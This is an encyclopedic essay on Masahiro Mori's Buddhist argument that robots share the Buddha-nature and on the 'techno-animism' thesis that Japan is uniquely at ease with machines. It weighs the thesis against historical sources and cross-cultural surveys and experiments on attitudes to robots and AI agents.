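# Masahiro Mori, Japanese techno-animism and the moral status of machines

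## What did Masahiro Mori say about robots and the Buddha-nature?

Masahiro Mori (1927–2025) was a Japanese roboticist and lay Buddhist who taught engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Outside Japan he is known mostly for the "uncanny valley", the idea that a machine that looks almost human can repel people. In a 1974 introduction to Buddhism, he argued that robots have the Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. Writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence still cite the book, some as evidence that Japan is at ease with machines and others as a source of reasons to treat machines with respect.

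Mori came to robotics by working on mechanical hands and built a three-fingered mechanism in 1963, as he told Paré and Grimaud (2012), who interviewed him in Tokyo in 2009. In his two-page 1970 essay on the uncanny valley, he proposed that people warm to robots as they grow more humanlike, but that just short of full likeness the warmth turns to revulsion, so designers should stop before that point. *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"* (Borody, 2013) describes how he reconsidered both ends of the essay's curve in 2005. He no longer found corpses uncanny, since the dead have stopped suffering, and he placed the faces of Buddhist statues at the top, above the healthy person.

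Around 1970 he also founded the Mukta Research Institute, a think tank of 28 people who advised companies on technical problems and did exercises to open their minds. He chose the Sanskrit word *mukta* to translate the Japanese *jizai*, roughly "freedom". Mori told Paré and Grimaud that his serious study of Buddhism began when the group spent its year-end party meditating at a temple, and the instructor asked whether people who ran an institute of freedom knew what freedom was. Kimura (2015), in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism*, instead traces it to Mori's time as an engineering student, when he took to heart the charge that engineers have no philosophy. In the 1980s he started Robocon, a contest for robots built by students, which he regarded as Buddhist practice under another name.

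Baffelli (2021) points out in *The Android and the Fax* that the Japanese title of Mori's 1974 book means "Masahiro Mori's Introduction to Buddhism". Charles Terry's 1981 English translation has a more striking title, *The Buddha in the Robot*, but the original describes the contents better. Mori was explaining Buddhism to lay readers, and he used machines to do so because they were what he knew.

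### The concepts behind the argument

A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for its own sake. Torturing a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a parked car wrongs the car's owner rather than the car. Mori's argument is about a different property, Buddha-nature, and whether that property confers moral status is a separate question.

The property is the Buddha-nature. A well-known formula in Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that prevails in East Asia, ascribes it to all sentient beings, but Buddhists have long disagreed about what has it. The Buddhist scholar Shigeki Moro (2020) describes several positions in *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-Nature, Ethics"). Ordinary doctrine counts animals as sentient beings, but not plants. The Hossō school held that even some sentient beings lack the Buddha-nature. Thinkers of the Japanese Tendai school taught that grasses and trees become buddhas,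 and writings in this tradition also mention walls, tiles and stones. The Tendai monk Annen even held that plants can aspire to awakening and then practise towards it.

Mori takes the broader view in this dispute, though he does not go as far as Annen. He extends "sentient beings" to stones and robots, much as Nikkyō Niwano did. Mori often cites Niwano, who founded the lay Buddhist movement Risshō Kōsei-kai. But Mori does not accept that insentient things aspire or practise, and Moro treats this as the decisive difference from the Tendai doctrine. A Buddhist can therefore reject Mori's starting point and still be a Buddhist.

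Emptiness is the teaching that nothing exists independently, because everything arises from conditions. In this sense, a table is as empty as outer space. The classic statement is a line of the Heart Sutra, a scripture of fewer than 300 Chinese characters: "form is indeed emptiness; emptiness is indeed form". Schodt (2020), who first met Mori in 1986, reports in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* that Mori chanted this sutra while gargling in the morning and when he lost his temper while driving. When Mori became chairman of the Robotics Society of Japan in 1987, he applied the line to robotics in a letter to the members. He wrote that a robot has a form, yet the shapes it might take and the uses people might find for it are infinite.

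Discussions of Mori often bring up Shinto and animism, though he made little use of either term. Shinto is the Japanese tradition of rites for kami, the gods or spirits associated with places, natural things, ancestors and some objects. Animism means attributing life, mind or spirit to things that are not biologically alive. Borody notes with some surprise that the 1974 book does not mention Shinto, and Mori told Paré and Grimaud that he took Shinto to be centred on ancestor worship and did not know much about it. Baffelli also distinguishes Mori's position from animism, because for Mori humans and machines are fundamentally the same kind of thing, which does not require a spirit inside the machine. Kimura makes the same distinction in *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human* (2016).

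That seems right for the 1974 argument, but Mori did not always talk so carefully. In a 2011 newspaper interview, which Borody quotes, he said that robots, plants, stones and humans "all have a spirit", and that he thanks his chopsticks. He may have been being playful, but taken at face value these remarks are animism.

### From "all things" to machines

The chapter on the robot's Buddha-nature, which the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* has republished in adapted form, starts with a young man's question: if everyone has a Buddha-nature, is it in the head, the heart or somewhere else? Mori first answers from scripture. The Buddha said that "all things" have the Buddha-nature, so Mori reasons that rocks, rivers, insects and bacteria must have it, and so must the machines that he and his colleagues build.

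Mori's conclusion follows directly from a wholly Buddhist premise and does not depend on anything particular to robots, so the same argument would apply to a teaspoon. He still has to explain what the conclusion could mean, since he admits that he cannot remember ever putting a Buddha-nature into a robot.

Mori draws here on the thirteenth-century Zen master Dōgen, freely paraphrasing a lecture by Yuian Iwasawa. In this account, the Buddha-nature has no physical form and fills the whole body down to each hair, unlike an organ such as the liver. It is equally present in earth, wind and sea, in things that feel and things that don't, and everything that exists is made of it. Mori himself interprets the Buddha-nature as the principle or law that moves everything. This differs greatly from the textbook meaning, a capacity for awakening, because a being might lack that capacity but nothing could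 lack the law that moves everything. On Mori's reading, the young man's question has no answer because it treats a law as if it were a part.

Mori thinks people miss this because they value only what suits them. Carrion, for example, disgusts humans but feeds vultures. One summer the reservoir at Okutama, Tokyo's main source of water, ran dangerously low. A typhoon then filled it, and people were relieved until the overflow swept away houses downstream. The water and its Buddha-nature were the same throughout. Mori also tells the story of the Buddha's cousin Devadatta, whom the Buddha called a benefactor even though Devadatta had tried to murder him. So far, Mori's argument uses Buddhist teaching and examples from nature, but no engineering.

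Mori connects emptiness to machines through an example from geography. People say that the sea surrounds the land, but on a globe one can equally say that the land surrounds the sea. Land and sea illustrate emptiness because each gets its identity from the other.

### The driver and the car

Driving to work one day, Mori wondered why he was so sure that he was driving the car. It would turn only if he moved his hands in a particular way, and stop only if he moved his foot. He concluded that controlling something also means being controlled by it.

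Mori considers the reply that automation would remove the burden. A door might open at a spoken command, or even at a thought, and artificial arms already responded to the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles. Mori answers that someone must still think the command, so the machine then controls the mind as well. To show that the effect does not depend on minds, he gives the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. One can say either that the thermostat controls the room's temperature or that the temperature controls the thermostat. Mori thinks that the thermostat, heater and air work as one unit, and that people ask which is in charge because they have given them separate names.

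The thermostat passage is correct as a description of a feedback loop, since influence runs both ways and no part comes first. Borody reports that Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book on control in animals and machines, entranced Mori when it came out in Japanese.

But two things can influence each other without having equal control. The thermostat has a set temperature that the loop pulls the room towards, and the room has no equivalent setting. Similarly, the driver chooses the destination, while the car limits how the driver can get there, as a mountain path also does. So Mori's examples support the claim that controller and controlled depend on each other. His conclusion needs something like the further claim that the difference between setting a goal and limiting how it can be reached is an illusion, and the examples don't show that.

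### The robot that looks for a socket

Mori considers the popular objection that humans have wills and machines do not, so it is insulting to deny that machines are subordinate. He replies by asking what a will is.

Mori says he could build a robot that looks for an electric socket whenever its batteries run low. An onlooker would think it moved of its own free will, but Mori, as its designer, gave it that appetite and so caused it to act as it does. He claims to have the same relation to the Buddha as the robot has to him. In his view, the Buddha created him, "by the emptiness", and every blink of his eyelids follows from the Buddha's will. He holds that no human body or mind can depart from the Buddha's laws, even for a moment.

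Mori's comparison between the robot and a human rests on a Buddhist premise and holds only in part. When Paré and Grimaud met him, Mori described the Buddha as the truth of the universe. If that is what he means, "the Buddha's will" is a figure of speech for law. The comparison then fails on purpose, because Mori had a purpose in giving the robot its appetite and a law has none. It still holds in that neither the robot nor the human chose the drives it started with.

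From here Mori can give a proper derivation in place of the opening appeal to scripture. Set out in order, it goes:

1. Everything, humans included, is an appearance that emptiness brings into being.
2. Whatever such an appearance makes also comes from emptiness.
3. Humans make machines.
4. So machines come from emptiness, and share in the Buddha-nature as rocks and trees do.

Only the third line is about engineering, and nobody disputes it. The first two are Buddhist doctrine, as is the assumption that whatever comes from emptiness shares in the Buddha-nature. A reader who doesn't hold these beliefs could accept the examples of the car, the thermostat and the hungry robot and still have no reason to accept the fourth line. The chapter uses these examples instead to weaken the reader's sense of standing outside the system and giving it orders.

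Mori concludes that people should stop thinking of themselves as the operators of machines, because "the buddhanature is operating the buddhanature". He ends by calling on people to respect the Buddha-nature in machines as in everything else.

### The later version: an animal as a machine without gaps

Mori's claims about robots became bolder over forty years. In the 1974 book, in a sentence that Borody quotes, he wrote that robots have "the potential for attaining buddhahood". In a 2014 book on robotics, he wrote that a robot is already enlightened just as it is, without human delusion, and that giving it self-consciousness would be uncalled for. One source of this change was his Zen training. In an exchange that Moro cites, Mori's meditation teacher, Eizan Gotō, told him that tools already show the Buddha-nature in full and only humans go astray.

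Takeshi Kimura, a scholar of religion, says that this sentence baffled him, as did another from the same book, which calls an animal a "machine without gaps". The first seems to say that a thing that has never practised can be awakened, and the second sounds mechanistic for a Buddhist. Kimura interprets Mori's position through the Buddhist idea of emptiness. On this reading, robots, like everything else, consist of the elements of the universe, which conditions have brought together for a time. Mori calls the power that forms them *saṃskāra*, a Sanskrit term for what shapes and conditions things, and describes its work as activity, making and control. It produces both natural and made things, which differ in their level of organisation, from atoms and molecules up to more complex things. In this view, it is a mistake to treat living and non-living things as opposites.

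Mori uses household appliances to explain the formative power. Appliances vary widely, but they rely on a handful of effects, which in turn rely on electricity: heating, electromagnetism, electrochemistry and discharge. He suggests that if the universe contained nothing but electricity, electricity would be its *saṃskāra*. Kimura remarks that because he has never built an appliance, he can understand this intellectually but not in the bodily way that Mori seems to.

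It is ordinary science that animals and robots consist of the same elements, but this does not show that the line between living and non-living is a mistake. Things made of the same elements can still differ in how they are organised, as diamond and graphite do. To show that the line is a mistake, Mori again needs the Buddhist premise that distinctions of this kind are provisional.

Mori also had a separate reason for thinking that robots have the Buddha-nature. Students at Robocon become so absorbed in their machines that they forget themselves, and Mori took this to be the experience described in the Diamond Sutra. He says the robot has led them onto the Buddhist path, as a bodhisattva (a being who works for the awakening of others) would, and so it too has the Buddha-nature. This argument depends on what a robot does for people and hardly at all on its internal makeup.

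### Does Mori need the free agents he denies?

Mori says that people do not really operate machines and that every human movement follows from the Buddha's will, yet he also describes people as acting. In his argument, he designs the robot and causes it to act. He ends the chapter by telling readers that they have failed to be what they ought to be, citing floods and car accidents as a warning, and asking them to do better. Elsewhere in the 1974 book, in a passage Kimura quotes, he says that people must reach a spiritual height from which they can control the combined power of humans and machines, and that religion's job is to bring them there. If nobody operates anything, it is hard to see whom he is addressing. Borody makes the related criticism that humans are both one with everything and separate individuals, and that Mori blurs the two, which Borody considers a serious philosophical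 flaw.

A defender can reply that the two descriptions hold at different levels. Mahayana philosophers commonly distinguish conventional truth, in which there are drivers and cars, from ultimate truth, in which there are no independent things. The same distinction applies to Mori's appliances, since it is true both that the kettle boils the water and that electricity does. Mori makes the idea explicit in his late writings. In a 2019 television interview, the subject of Marui (2022), in *The Idea of Fusing Duality into Unity*, he presented the fusing of opposites as the core of Buddhist thought, with the accelerator and brake of a car as his example. Each pedal is useless without the other, but they remain distinct.

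The reply removes the outright contradiction. It also fits much of the 1974 text, where Mori says that the Buddha gives humans a will and that they impose it on machines. On that reading, he denies only a will that stands outside all law. Many philosophers with no interest in Buddhism also deny such a will, yet still hold people responsible for what they do. The reply fits less well with Mori's instruction to stop thinking that we operate machines, because if both descriptions are true at their own level, there is nothing wrong with thinking that in everyday life.

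It is harder to derive an "ought" from Mori's view. If everything that happens is the Buddha-nature at work, that includes careless driving and the crash it causes. Mori's later doctrine says that good and bad both go back to a ground that is neither. Interviewed in *One being for two origins* (Weng, 2016), Mori's co-author, the social psychologist Hiroko Kamide, applies this to technology, which is neither good nor bad in itself but becomes one or the other through the mindset of the people who use it. Marui likewise reports that turning bad back into good requires mental control. Both statements put the whole moral burden at the everyday level, on human beings who can manage their minds well or badly. Mori can therefore keep his two levels, but a driver cannot work out how to treat the car from the claim alone that the Buddha-nature operates the Buddha-nature.

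## How did Mori come to stand for a contrast between Japan and the West?

*The Buddha in the Robot* appeared in English in 1981, when foreign journalists were trying to explain Japan's lead in industrial robots. Writing in the New York Times in January 1982, Henry Scott Stokes counted 140 robot manufacturers in Japan and 20 in the United States, where the modern industry had started. Borody retells Stokes's descriptions of Shinto priests blessing new robots, employees applauding the new member of the team, and workers wishing the machines good morning. Miyanaga, in *Popularity of Robots in Japan*, puts Japan's share of the world's robots at about 70% and asks why they had caused no "culture shock" there. Schodt took up much the same question in *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, which he began researching in the mid-1980s, when many people in Japan expected the next century to be Japan's.

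Religion was one proposed explanation for the contrast between Japan and the West. Mori was an obvious person to cite in support of it, because he was a prominent roboticist who had written a religious book about machines.

### The contrast at its strongest

The Western half of the argument starts from Genesis, where one God creates the world and gives humans dominion over the rest of it. Anyone who builds a humanlike machine is therefore doing work that belongs to God. The machine is also property, so if it can think, it is a slave and may revolt, as machines do in Western fiction from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) to *The Terminator*. In Japan, on this account, people drew no sharp line between humans and everything else. Buddha-nature is in all things and kami are in many of them, so a robot does not usurp anyone's place and has no reason to rebel.

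Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot hero Astro Boy, gave Stokes a short version in 1982. He said that Christians in the West place man above the world around him, while for the Japanese "everything is fused together", including robots. Japan therefore offered "no resistance, just simple quiet acceptance". This explanation later became common in journalism. The Dish's *Robots And Religion, East And West* (2010) reported the roboticist Heather Knight's view that the Japanese are open to robots "on account of animism". Rees begins *Uncanny Valets*, an essay whose title plays on Mori's phrase, by contrasting the Terminator with an East that is "far more welcoming".

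Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2006 that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto regards the world as full of kami. He wrote that the robots' "own sanctity makes them natural partners to human beings", in a passage that the anthropologist Fabio Gygi quotes in *Robot Companions*.

Naho Kitano gave a fuller account the same year in *'Rinri'*. Kitano writes that people in Japan have believed since prehistory that the sun, mountains and trees have spirits, and later extended the belief to tools. In pre-modern times they often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of first use, when they believed it took on its own spirit. Some still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine to be burned. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for its safety and for the success of the robot industry.

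*Rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, literally means the reasonable way to keep human relationships orderly and harmonious. People should act according to their places in these relationships. Kitano gives the robot a place too. If its owner treats it properly, it should respect the owner and behave well. But Kitano warns against confusing the robot's spirit with the independent minds of robots in Western science fiction, because the robot has an identity only while its owner is using it.

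Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, added slavery to the argument in his 2018 essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. Ito argues that herding and farming taught people to think they could own nature, and that ownership made mass slavery possible. Slave owners then lived in fear of revolt. He notes that planters in colonial America argued over whether to convert their slaves to Christianity, because some expected to lose any slave who converted. In Japan, he writes, nobody could grant or deny a thing its spirituality, since everything already has a spirit. He wonders whether the fear of an uprising is almost uniquely Judeo-Christian and now feeds the fear of robots.

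Ito also writes that Shinto "remains the official national religion of Japan", but Japan has no official religion. The Allied occupation ended state sponsorship of Shinto in December 1945, and the 1947 constitution forbids the state to engage in religious activity or give privileges to any religious organisation. Before that, as Gygi notes, Shinto was tied to a state cult of the emperor, and many progressive thinkers have kept their distance from it since. Ito's argument about spirits can hold without this claim, but the claim wrongly suggests that the Japanese state endorses the worldview he describes.

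Ito presents the slavery argument as a conjecture. It fits *R.U.R.* fairly well, since the play's manufactured workers rise up and wipe out humanity, and Čapek's word "robot" comes from a Czech word for the forced labour of serfs. For the argument to hold, Japanese stories must also lack such uprisings.

These writers agree that Japan is at ease with robots, but they mean different things by it. For Ito, respect for all things is a reason to consider what rights robots deserve. For Kitano, a robot is in harmony with its owner because it belongs to the owner, so her account could leave human mastery unchanged. Tezuka, as Borody quotes him, mentions no Japanese religion, though Ito introduces his remark as a comment on Buddhism and robots.

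### From a Kyoto lecture to "techno-animism"

The idea is older than the foreign interest of the 1980s. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), traced it to a keynote lecture that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave in 1973 at an international conference of industrial designers in Kyoto. Umesao said that animism was still alive in Japan. In his account, cities had spread over much of the countryside where the gods used to live, but the gods had moved into buildings, machines and tools. He pointed to the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw ornaments on cars and bicycles and setting out rice cakes for the telephone and the television.

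The earliest use of "techno-animism" that Kureha found is in a 1983 essay by the anthropologist Takuji Okuno, "An Introduction to Techno-Animism". Okuno used the term to mean treating machines with the same familiarity as other living things. He credited Buddhism with this attitude, and contrasted East Asia with Western Europe, where he argued that Christianity had taught people to rank humans above animals and machines. In a 2002 book he wrote that East Asians had once talked with the plants and animals around them, and that young people now had similar relations with cars, mobile phones, computers and robots.

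Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science, made a similar argument from Shinto in 1985. He wrote that everything in the natural environment has a soul, and that things made from natural materials therefore have one too. He gave the example of factory workers who named their robots. Kitano later built on Yoshida's book, extending the argument to objects made of mechanical parts.

Much of this was written for foreigners. Umesao spoke to an international audience and edited a 1985 guide to Japanese civilisation for foreign readers, which mentioned the new term. The car maker Mazda published Yoshida's book in English. Kureha also sees the environmental debates of the time as a model for the argument. The American historian Lynn White had blamed the ecological crisis on the Judeo-Christian belief that humans should rule nature, and in 1974 Masao Watanabe contrasted this with a Japanese view of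 humans as part of nature. Okuno applies the same contrast to machines.

Foreign scholars then put the term to other uses. In *Millennial Monsters* (2006), the anthropologist Anne Allison used it to describe how Japanese popular culture mixes spirits, robots and animals, and the affection people feel for toys and branded characters. Kureha credits her with spreading the word abroad, though she was writing about Japanese consumer capitalism, not how society should receive robots. Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok, in a 2013 article that Gygi discusses, sought an alternative to the Western division between active subjects and passive objects. They treated Shinto as a "cosmogram", a concrete model of the cosmos that a society shares, to avoid making claims about what Japanese people believe. They valued it as "a vehicle for rethinking relations with the non-human world". By then, scholars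 were using the contrast to criticise Western thought as well as to explain Japan.

Kureha divides what he calls the techno-animism thesis into three claims. The first is an observation that the Japanese have an animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts that Westerners lack. The second explains this attitude by their traditional, especially religious, view of nature, and the third is a judgement that it suits future society. This judgement has attracted writers on AI ethics. In *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, a summary of Kitano's article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wright (2021) calls the Japanese approach "a beautiful sight" and recommends grounding relations with technology in respect.

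Roboticists also took up the explanation. Kureha quotes Eiji Nakano, who attributed the belief that things have souls to Japan's forest culture, and Kōhei Ogawa, a designer of the android preacher Mindar, who told the BBC that Japanese people can see a god in any object. In *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford thesis based on fieldwork in Japan in 2025, Gray (2026) found that people who build or live with robots often attributed their receptivity to Shinto, Buddhism and memories of friendly robots in popular culture. One elderly man with a companion robot mentioned the cartoon character Doraemon. Gray treats such explanations as vocabularies people use to understand and justify what they do, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview.

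### Mori as a witness

Metzler and Lewis (2008), in *Ethical Views, Religious Views, and Acceptance of Robotic Applications*, cite Mori to support the contrast. They start from a Chicago Tribune writer's remark that Shinto and Buddhism are "extraordinarily open to robots in people's lives", and support it with a passage in which Mori denies that a buddha would see people as masters and machines as their slaves. For the Western side, they quote the Protestant theologian Paul Tillich, who held that everything in nature has some element of subjectivity but that manufactured objects are mere things.

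Mori and Tillich disagree, and their religions help explain why. But Mori was describing how machines look to a buddha, which is poor evidence of how they look to most people in Japan. Metzler and Lewis's survey doesn't provide better evidence of this, because most of its 75 participants were students, staff or alumni of Oklahoma City University.

Mori's book may even count against the contrast between Japan and the West that it is used to support. He wrote it for Japanese readers, and he spends much of the chapter on Buddha-nature trying to persuade them that they are not the masters of their machines. He would not have needed to do so if they had already shared his view.

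Borody instead claims that Mori's pacifist approach "best represents the postwar Japanese thinking about the role of robotic technology". After Japan renounced war in Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, its engineers developed robots mainly for profit and comfort, while military needs drove much of the work in the United States and the Soviet Union. Borody suggests that if the Axis powers had won, the Americans and Soviets might have been the ones making peaceful robots. He finds Tezuka's explanation convincing only "on a surface level", because it does not fit Japan's use of technology for conquest before 1945. In Borody's account, Mori represents a period of Japanese history, and an ancient national outlook would not explain why that period began when it did.

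Borody adds that Mori directly influenced some advanced humanoids, including Honda's Asimo, through the Mukta Institute. But the engineers may have had other inspirations. Toru Takenaka, a chief engineer behind Asimo, said that he belonged to the "Atom generation", after the Japanese name for Astro Boy. MIT Technology Review reported that when Western observers wondered why Japan was pushing so hard to build humanoids, Japanese researchers answered that a cartoon had inspired them.

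### How well does Mori fit the contrast?

Mori fits the Buddhist explanation of the contrast much better than the Shinto one. His book argues from Buddhism and does not mention Shinto, so it cannot support Geraci's or Kitano's explanation. Okuno's is closer because it credits Buddhism. In the 2011 interview in which Mori said that robots and stones have a spirit, he also said that a squeaking door hinge is crying out for oil. That kind of remark would support the thesis, but he made it 37 years after the book that writers usually cite.

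Mori also seems to have been unusual among his colleagues. Kimura writes that he has met few roboticists who connect the way they live with the machines they design. He adds that when they turn to philosophy, it is usually for technical help, such as deciding what cognition is before building it into a robot. Kimura says he has known only a few roboticists, so this is only his impression. Schodt's portrait of Mori in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* gives a similar picture. If the phone rang while Mori was chanting sutras, his young daughter would tell the caller that Papa was busy with his mantra and to ring back later.

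Kimura doubts that the wider public shares Mori's view either. He writes that people can accept that a dog has the Buddha-nature but do not normally find it easy to accept that a robot does, and that many Japanese people now encounter Buddhism only at funerals. A defender of the thesis could answer that religion influences people without their noticing. Kimura finds this possibility intriguing. He was already researching robot ethics when he came across a European researcher's argument that Shinto had influenced Japanese designs, which made him notice a religious side to the technology. Unconscious influence would explain why few engineers talk like Mori, but it would also make Mori's book much less useful as evidence, since he was fully conscious of his Buddhism.

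In his 2014 book on robotics, which Kimura quotes, Mori wrote that the inner life people develop through pet robots is of a low order. Anyone who cites him to explain the appeal of robot companions needs to account for this view.

### Japanese machines that turn on people

Japan has its own stories of made things that turn against people, even though rebellious creations are also on the Western side of the contrast. Some of these stories are centuries older than *R.U.R.* In the folklore of *tsukumogami*, a tool used for long enough acquires a soul and becomes a god or a monster. Kureha notes that the tradition goes back at least to the *Tsukumogami-ki*, an illustrated tale from the Muromachi period (roughly the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries), and has forerunners in a collection from the earlier Heian period. In the tale, discarded household tools take revenge on humans, but later repent,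 take up Buddhist practice and become buddhas.

The story supports one part of the thesis, since it shows people in Japan imagining tools with souls long before there were robots. It places that idea earlier than Umesao, Okuno and Kitano do, because they treat the belief that artefacts have souls as a later extension of beliefs about nature. But it undermines the assumption that a thing with a soul will be a friend. Kureha points out that people can treat a thing as alive without being friendly to it, as when someone hits a television for showing a bad picture. *R.U.R.* can be read as teaching people to treat their tools well, just as the tale can, so that lesson doesn't set Japan apart from the West.

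Fear of machines was also common in Japanese fiction before the Second World War. The literary scholar Miri Nakamura (2002), whom Borody cites, uses the term "mechanical uncanny" for writing that blurs the line between the natural and the artificial. Machines in these works stood for progress, but also for "fear and degeneration", and Nakamura reads much of this literature as an attempt to undermine people's faith in the machine age. Tezuka's claim that Japan had none of the West's doubts about robots may be true of the readers of Astro Boy, which began in 1951, but not of the generation before them.

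The best early example on the Japanese side is Gakutensoku, a robot that the biologist Makoto Nishimura built in Osaka and first exhibited in Kyoto in 1928. Its name means "learning from the laws of nature". Compressed air moved its head and hands and changed its expression. When the lamp in its left hand lit up, it began to write with the pen in its right. Nishimura disliked the idea of robots as slaves, particularly as *R.U.R.* presented them, and wanted to make one that would be a friend and an inspiration to people.

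At least one Japanese builder, Nishimura, wanted a friendly robot more than twenty years before Astro Boy. He was responding to the Western story of the machine as slave, which troubled him, rather than simply assuming that robots would be friends. He left his university post in 1926 to build the robot.

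## Are Japanese attitudes to machines distinctive, and does religion explain them?

Surveys mostly have not shown that people in Japan like robots more than people elsewhere do, but they suggest that people in Japan are more willing to say that an object can have a soul. Kureha distinguishes these two attitudes, which defenders of the techno-animism thesis usually conflate.

He cites a 2016 study in which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked why children abuse robots. The children saw the robot as humanlike and not as a mere machine, but they mistreated it anyway, out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to. If they were curious, the robot's likeness to a person may have been part of the reason they mistreated it.

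### Do the Japanese like robots more?

In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire, with statements such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". About half came from universities and half from online communities for fans of Sony's robot dog, Aibo. Higher scores on the five-point scale mean a more negative attitude. On interacting with robots, the Americans were the least negative (1.49), followed by the British (1.67), the Japanese (1.75), the Germans (2.10) and the Chinese (2.17). The Mexicans scored 3.64, but there were only 21 of them.

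Japan did not differ significantly from the United States, but it was significantly less negative than Germany and China. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese worry about what robots will do to society, but their own figures give this little support. Japan had the third-lowest score on the questions about society, well below Germany's. The Japanese scored highest only on the questions about robots and emotions, where they differed significantly only from the Germans. Recruitment may also have made Japanese attitudes look more positive than they were, since Aibo fans were more positive than other people and made up 60% of the Japanese sample, against 38% of the German one. The study is therefore good evidence that the Japanese are not uniquely fond of robots, but poor evidence that they are unusually wary of them.

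Another weakness of questionnaires is that people may give the answer they think others expect. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, therefore added implicit association tests to their comparison of 479 American and 237 Japanese university staff. In these tests, people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. Sorting faster when "robot" shares a key with "unpleasant" than with "pleasant" counts as a negative association.

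On the questionnaire, men in both countries preferred people to robots, though the Japanese preference was slightly weaker (1.76 points on a seven-point scale, against 2.23 for the Americans). On the pleasantness test, both groups of men had the same average score in favour of humans. On a second test, which paired robots with weapons, the Americans made the association more strongly. Kureha reports only that the implicit measures found no national difference, which is true of the pleasantness test but not the weapons test. MacDorman and colleagues warn that such tests can pick up associations from the surrounding culture that a person does not endorse, and armed robots are common in American films. The Japanese sample was also 95% male.

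A later comparison with the Netherlands had a similar result. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) found that Japanese participants gave more positive answers than Dutch participants when asked directly, but the two groups did not differ on implicit tests, where both moderately preferred humans. Only 320 of the 669 people recruited finished both parts, and far more Japanese than Dutch participants dropped out with incomplete data. Kureha suggests that people in Japan may be under more pressure to sound favourable to robots, as a possible explanation of MacDorman's results, and this could explain the later results too.

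Other studies offer little support for the thesis. Kureha reports that Haring and colleagues (2014) found Japanese and European students equally positive about robots, although the Japanese liked humanoid ones more. A 2015 comparison with Britain also found that preference for humanoids. But in 2017 Hiroko Kamide (Mori's co-author) and Tatsuo Arai found Americans more comfortable with humanoids than the Japanese were. *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction*, Kanya's 2024 diploma thesis from Vienna, compared Japan with Austria and did not confirm Japan's robot-friendly reputation either.

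The evidence on souls is more favourable to the thesis. Kureha describes a 1999 survey that asked whether both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. More people said yes in Japan than among school and university students in Britain and Ireland. In a 2020 comparison of Japanese and American students, significantly more of the Japanese said that a soul can dwell in a thing. Kureha distinguishes these considered answers from the automatic reactions that people have everywhere. For example, psychologists have known since the 1940s that people see moving triangles on a screen as alive, even though they don't treat them as living things.

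### Cooperating with an artificial agent

Most of these surveys are more than ten years old, and their respondents were not thinking of conversational software. When Bartneck's team asked 230 Aibo fans what robots reminded them of, 188 said machines.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested behaviour instead of opinions. They had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small sums of money, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each gains by defecting if the other cooperates. Some participants played against a person and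 others against an AI agent, which cooperated as often as people in the same position had.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player in the Trust game already knows that the partner has cooperated, so taking the 100 points is clearly exploitation. Americans did this to an AI far more often than to a person. Studies usually find that people cooperate less with machines, and *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that researchers now call this the "machine penalty". Karpus and colleagues had predicted that the Japanese would show it too, perhaps less strongly, but could not detect it. Japanese players who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did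 so, 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This is the best evidence that Japan is distinctive, and it concerns behavior. But the paper's statement that exploitation of machines is "absent in Japan" goes too far. Japanese participants cooperated less with the AI than with humans in the Trust game, by ten percentage points, and with fewer than a hundred people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The data support the weaker conclusion that the drop in cooperation with AI is smaller in Japan than in the United States, mainly in the Trust game. The Japanese sessions took place between June and August 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so this 2025 paper does not measure how people treat the AI systems they now use every day.

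### Does the attitude come from religion?

Karpus and colleagues asked their players how religious they were. The difference between the countries in the Trust game remained after controlling for their answers, age, gender and knowledge of game theory. This is only weak evidence against a religious origin, since someone can take a worn-out doll to a temple without claiming to be religious. Similarly, MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism to explain why Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally.

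The religious explanation usually assumes that the Japanese lived in harmony with nature and later extended the same friendliness to machines. Kureha argues from historical research that this harmony is largely a myth. The historian Katsutaka Hōjō describes how people stripped the countryside of trees, most severely from the late sixteenth century into the Edo period (1603–1868). The green village landscape of popular memory owes much to cedar planting and rural depopulation after the Second World War. Conrad Totman, in his history of Japanese forestry, found that the shogunate and the villages saved the remaining forests by restricting felling and planting trees, for practical reasons rather than love of nature. According to the scholar of religion Ikuo Nakamura, memorial rites for whales, a common example of kindness to animals, came from awe and fear.

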